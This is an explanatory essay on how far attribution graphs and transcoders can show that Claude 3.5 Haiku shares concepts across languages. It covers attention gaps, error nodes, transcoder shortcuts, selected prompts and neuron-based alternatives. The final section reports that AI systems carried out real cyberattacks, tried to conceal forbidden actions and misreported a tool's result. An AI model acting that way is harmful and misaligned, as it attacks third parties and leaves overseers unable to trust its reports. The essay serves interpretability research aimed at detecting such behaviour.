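Much of the case for shared circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on attribution graphs. These graphs show what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why the heads attend to those tokens. They also describe a replacement model, which can produce the same output as the original through different computations. Researchers chose which graphs to publish and grouped the features by hand. Depending on the problem, the model could look more or less multilingual than it is.

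### Why a head attends where it does

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the attention gap with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", probably using an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. The graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that led the head to the name.

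Because of this gap, a graph can also miss how a model chose its answer. When asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these features matter. How they direct attention is still largely conjecture.

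Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention wasn't central to the computation, and that in many others the gap makes their graphs "essentially useless". The antonym prompts fall in between. Their graphs explain how Haiku recognises "petit" and the request for an opposite, and how it gets from the idea of largeness to "grand". But the step from smallness to largeness seems to run through attention, and the diagrams can only mark it with a dotted line.

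That step is the operation Haiku supposedly shares across languages, so the evidence for sharing it comes from the swaps rather than the graphs. If the antonym features work only by redirecting attention, holding the attention patterns fixed during an intervention would block their effect. The synonym swap did change the answer, so either the patterns were free to change in that experiment, or the features can also affect the answer without changing them.

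The same antonym features could also direct attention somewhat differently in each language. In Gemma-2 2B, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for different languages used mostly the same heads but partly different signals to direct them. A graph with frozen attention would not show this difference, so the English, French and Chinese graphs could look more alike than the circuits they represent.

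One remedy is to attribute attention to pairs of features. A head at position $d$ scores an earlier position $s$ by comparing their vectors through a matrix $W$. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ make up the vector at $d$, and features with activations $b_j$ and directions $u_j$ make up the vector at $s$, the score is

$$x_d^{T} W x_s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T} W u_j\right).$$

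Each term pairs one feature at the query position, which the head attends from, with one at the key position, which it attends to. In the French prompt, a large term for "antonym" and "small" would mean that the request for an opposite makes the head attend to "petit". The number of terms makes this difficult. Haiku's transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so a single head has about 55,000 pairs for two positions, not counting errors. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may work together, so the pairs for any one head could be misleading.

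Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have since applied this idea in *Circuits Updates*, using interactions between query features and key features to explain attention in Haiku on multiple-choice questions. They describe the work as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting. In May 2026, Anthropic added HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying what attention heads do, to the Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for this research. Applying the query-key analysis to the three antonym prompts would show whether one pair of shared features dominates in every language or whether features for French and Chinese also help to direct the heads.

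### Errors and features that are switched off

Researchers can't interpret error nodes or trace them further back. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike the text that transcoders learn from.

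Text in a less common language could cause a milder version of the same problem. If the transcoder reconstructs Chinese less well than English, more of the Chinese circuit will end up in error nodes. A shared feature that is important in both languages might then appear in the English graph but not the Chinese one, which would make the count of 10 features in all three graphs too low. The missing activity could also be specific to Chinese, in which case the circuits would look more similar than they are. Comparing the share of influence that comes from errors in each language would indicate how serious the problem is, but not what the errors contain.

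The graphs also omit inactive features. This is usually convenient because almost all of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder are irrelevant to a given prompt. But a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model makes up an answer, it may be because these "can't answer" features were off, which a graph of active features can't show.

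The same limitation affects the evidence that English is the default output. In the English graph, the quotation-mark features weaken other features that block the word "large". These blocking features appear in the graph only because they are still partly active. Any that was completely suppressed would be missing, so the published graph could understate the suppression.

For inactive features, Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts. To find the "can't answer" features, they compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and examined features that were active on at least one of the two. A prompt and its translation are a natural pair. If a blocker is active on the French antonym prompt but not on the English one, it may have been completely suppressed on the English prompt.

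### How the substitute can take a shortcut

A transcoder can also reconstruct a model's activity accurately and still misrepresent how the model computed it. Small networks with known workings make this easiest to see. Suppose a network has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and has to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, which detect the possible differences:

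$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$, both pairs differ. Then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i = 1+1-1 = 1$. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1, so $i = 1-1 = 0$. The network needs both steps because the second layer takes the first layer's results as input.

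A cross-layer transcoder doesn't need them. Its first-layer features can read all four inputs and write to both layers. One feature can compute $a-b-c+d$, which is 4 for the inputs above and at most 2 for any others. With a threshold of 3, it responds only to that combination, and it can write the correct values for $e$, $h$ and $i$ at once. Of the 16 possible inputs, 12 have at least one pair that differs, so twelve such features reproduce both layers perfectly, and the transcoder's second layer stays inactive. The resulting graph has direct edges from the inputs to the answer, as if the network had looked it up in a table.

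The sparsity penalty is lower for this shortcut. When both pairs differ, the shortcut needs one active feature, while a transcoder that keeps the two steps needs at least one in each layer. If the quantity inside the penalty's tanh function is 3, the shortcut's feature adds 0.995λ to the penalty. If that feature also writes to the second layer with a decoder vector of the same length, the combined vector is √2 times longer, which raises the quantity to 4.24 and the penalty to 0.9996λ, an increase of less than 0.005λ. A separate second-layer feature would add another 0.995λ. In practice, a cross-layer transcoder trained on this network with a strong enough sparsity penalty learns to leave its second layer unused.

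### Could this hide or invent shared concepts?

The shortcut has limits in a language model. A transcoder feature reads from and writes to a single token position, and the replacement model keeps the original attention heads, so a feature can't combine "petit" with the request for an opposite until attention has brought information about both to the same position. A lookup table also needs a feature for every combination of word, language and task, so covering rare words would take many features. The shortcut is most plausible in the steps from a word for "small" to its meaning, because such words are common in every language and those steps can all take place on a single token.

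Suppose that on the token "petit" the model first recognised a French word, then represented the English word "small", and finally the general concept of smallness. One early transcoder feature could write the results of all three stages to their respective layers. The graph would then show "petit" directly activating a multilingual "small" feature, without the translation step. Not seeing an English stage in Haiku's graphs is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

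A shortcut could also hide shared concepts. An early feature for "petit" in French text might write directly to the activity that favours "grand", bypassing a shared representation that the model actually uses. The graph would then make the languages look more separate than they are in the model.

It is harder, though not impossible, for a transcoder to invent a shared concept. It could save a feature by merging a French "small" and an unrelated Chinese "small" into one feature whose encoder responds to either. But the merged feature would have to write the same vector in both languages, so the reconstruction would suffer if the model's MLPs wrote different ones. Merging them would help little unless the outputs were already similar. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for single concepts in Llama without using a transcoder, which suggests that shared concepts are not just a product of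 the transcoder.

The cross-layer graph for the capitals analogy about Copenhagen may skip a step that the model actually takes. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing one another, but the cross-layer graph shows none of this.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more generally, by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error can't be lower than

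$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

whatever the size of the response, so at this stage most of the error comes from its direction. Over more layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible for the errors in size. A real model rescales its activity after a change, but the replacement keeps dividing by the old numbers.

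Larger transcoders, the obvious way to reduce reconstruction error, did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. The path from Haiku's early language-detection features to its late output features crosses much of the model, so the graph is more reliable about which features are connected than about how strongly they act. The language swap is more convincing evidence for this path because it changed the original model's answer.

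Redrawing each antonym graph with per-layer transcoders would be a useful check. Their features can't write to later layers, so they are less able to skip a step, although they can be unfaithful in other ways. If an English stage appeared between "petit" and the shared "small" features, researchers could suppress it in the original model and see whether the French answer changed. Ameisen and colleagues also hope to train transcoders directly for faithfulness, instead of testing for it afterwards.

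### Chosen prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate covers all the topics they studied and depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying. They describe the published examples as success cases and existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates at least sometimes but not how common it is. They say that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small part of what the model does.

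Even if every published graph is accurate, selection can make shared concepts look more common than they are. In a hypothetical example, researchers trace 100 prompts, and the model uses shared concepts on half of them. A circuit with a few shared features is easier to read than one with many language-specific features, so the researchers understand 20 of the 50 shared circuits but only 5 of the others. Of the 25 graphs they understand, 80% show shared concepts, although the model uses such concepts on only 50% of the prompts.

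A failure to find features is also ambiguous. Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word. Similarly, if no shared features are visible for a multilingual prompt, either the model didn't use any or the transcoder missed them.

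The paragraph comparison avoids this problem because it counts active features on a wide range of texts, whether or not anyone can read the circuit. But it gives less evidence about how the model uses those features. Tracing a random sample of prompts in several languages and publishing all the graphs, including the unreadable ones, would show how typical the antonym circuit is.

### Features grouped by hand

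Researchers have to group features partly because a transcoder divides concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature should have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features in larger transcoders tended to be less general.

"Say large" is therefore the name of a group of features that researchers put together, and each feature may apply in different contexts. The counts of 20 and 10 out of 27 depend on which features the researchers put in the multilingual groups and on how finely this transcoder divides the idea of largeness. A transcoder with 3 million features might give quite different counts for the same model.

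Labels can also be wrong. For addition problems, researchers can check a feature on every possible pair of numbers, and this check exposed numerous mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature as being for sums ending in 5 when it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. No such complete check exists for words. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "notions of largeness" group together features that have different roles at different depths. If so, some features in Haiku's multilingual groups may have more specialised roles than the diagrams suggest, and those roles could differ between languages.

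Labelling is slow as well as subjective. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. Two projects from 2026 try to automate this work. ADAG groups the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses language models to annotate the graphs, and its method recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

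This is a high rate, and automation would make it practical to trace hundreds of translated prompts and apply the same grouping rules to all of them. But scoring such a test requires knowing the right intermediate step, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, in advance. Nobody knows beforehand whether Haiku's step from "petit" to "grand" passes through an English word or a shared concept. A language model could also be biased toward labeling ambiguous features as multilingual concepts, just as a person could. Automatic grouping works on the finished graph, so it can't restore attention steps or stages that the transcoder skipped.

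### When the dictionary treats languages unequally

A transcoder is trained on a sample of text and tends to learn more features for material that is common in that sample. If most of the sample is English, it might learn separate features for small objects, small amounts and small children in English, but only one broad feature for smallness in Chinese. The feature overlap between the languages would then be low even if the model represented smallness the same way in both.

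A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a general feature doesn't activate on cases covered by a more specific one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Similarly, a feature for smallness might activate in every language except English, which has its own. Someone comparing active features would then conclude that the model processes English separately, even though the separation came from the transcoder.

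Lindsey and colleagues say that, because of splitting, the generalisation they find is only a lower bound. This is a reasonable reading of the missing overlap, but the same imbalance can also exaggerate overlap. A transcoder with little capacity for French and Chinese might use one coarse feature for two words that the model distinguishes. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language to reduce such effects. A stronger test on Haiku would train several transcoders on different mixes of languages and check whether the same features remained shared.

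### The case for plain neurons

Using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder removes the need to choose training text for one. Arora and colleagues had already shown that about 200 neurons almost suffice for a subject–verb agreement task. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, made a broader case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose layers contain many alternative MLPs, or experts, only some of which run on each token.

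Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its activity into modes, each with a distinct role. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. In this scheme, a neuron that responds to two kinds of text can still be easy to interpret if later neurons use its output for the same purpose in both cases. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

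AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers then tested. A separate model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. The researchers also switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage on strong activations. New texts written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

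The test behind the 95% figure is easier than it looks, because random texts are usually about something else. To test a neuron described as responding to "small", the alternatives should include texts about tiny or young things that don't activate it. The 2.9% figure is an average, so it could hide a large increase in error in one language. If 1% of the test text were in Chinese and the error on that text doubled, the overall average would rise by only about 1%. Showing that weak activations are dispensable in every language would require a separate figure for each.

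In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. His main example is InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% of them were when the model had the same size and training data but used later improvements in architecture. If the same holds for language models, researchers may not need learned features to interpret them.

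The headline of The Information's newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* calls the work controversial, and the newsletter describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the method, as Anthropic does in its account of Claude. Independent tests on other models would be more persuasive than further results from either company.

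### The case for learned features

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in their 18-layer model. To build the neuron graphs, they set every activation below a threshold to zero. Per-layer transcoders did much better than these neurons on every measure the researchers used, and cross-layer transcoders did better still. Neuron graphs also tend to be longer, since the model may spread one concept over several neurons and layers.

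This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the 18-layer model and Qwen3.6 are very different and the two teams removed weak activations in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues removed everything below a threshold, while Tigges and colleagues treated strongly negative activations as important too. Arora and colleagues also found that the choice of attribution method greatly changes how many neurons a circuit needs. Settling it would require comparing transcoders and neurons on the same model and prompts, with the best attribution method for each.

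Neurons and transcoder features each have a weakness as measures of what languages share. Overlap between neurons can't be an artifact of transcoder training. But a neuron with two modes, one for French food and another for Chinese grammar, would be active in both languages without representing anything common to them. Counting active neurons would therefore overstate sharing, so researchers should compare modes instead. Transcoder features are more likely to separate the two uses, though they may also split one shared meaning into several features. If both methods identified the same concept as shared, the result would be hard to attribute to either method alone.

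Neither choice of unit solves the attention problem, since Arora and colleagues also held the attention patterns fixed.

### Three languages and a model outsiders can't test

English, French and Chinese are a good first test because they include two scripts and both close and distant relatives. But all three are widely used and have large amounts of text online, and they offer little evidence about languages with very few speakers or rich systems of word endings. For those languages, a model's shared features may be weaker, and the transcoder may describe them less accurately. The study by Gidi and colleagues covers 29 languages, but it examines only attention heads and verb agreement in open models.

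Attribution graphs are also limited to short prompts. Each graph explains one token, and graphs grow as the prompt gets longer. If each graph took one to two hours to understand, a 100-token paragraph would take 100 to 200 hours. The antonym circuits therefore don't show how Haiku keeps a French argument coherent over several paragraphs, or when it switches language in a conversation.

Most importantly, because Haiku is closed, researchers outside Anthropic can't train a second transcoder for it, let the attention patterns change, or test a fourth language. Similar results from open models support the general account, but a disagreement between, for example, Gemma and Haiku would be hard to interpret. Anthropic could partly solve this problem without releasing the model by letting outside researchers submit prompts and interventions.

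### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more weight on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

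Lindsey says the team needs to detect misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to find its causes afterwards. One concern is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, as Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. Another is that Claude and other systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to conceal forbidden actions, which created a demand for investigations.

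Circuit tracing belongs to the older programme, since it breaks a model into features and describes their connections. After the change, Anthropic will probably put less effort into better transcoders or a complete account of multilingual circuits, so some of the problems described above may remain unsolved for longer unless other groups take them up. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety.

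A change in priorities isn't evidence that the 2025 findings were wrong. The needs Lindsey describes concern the speed and usefulness of research, and would exist even if every Haiku graph were accurate. The team also still used the technique after its focus began to shift. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. Lindsey and colleagues had already described their method in 2025 as a stepping stone, and expected to replace it with significantly different ones.

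The same team has built newer tools for somewhat different questions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers as words. The original lens averages over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate correction for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

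Reading the middle layers more accurately could help researchers find a concept that a transcoder missed. But the J++ lens still expresses each concept as a token, so like the logit lens, it can't distinguish an English word from a shared concept that lies close to that word. To tell them apart, researchers still need interventions and an account of what later layers do with the activity.
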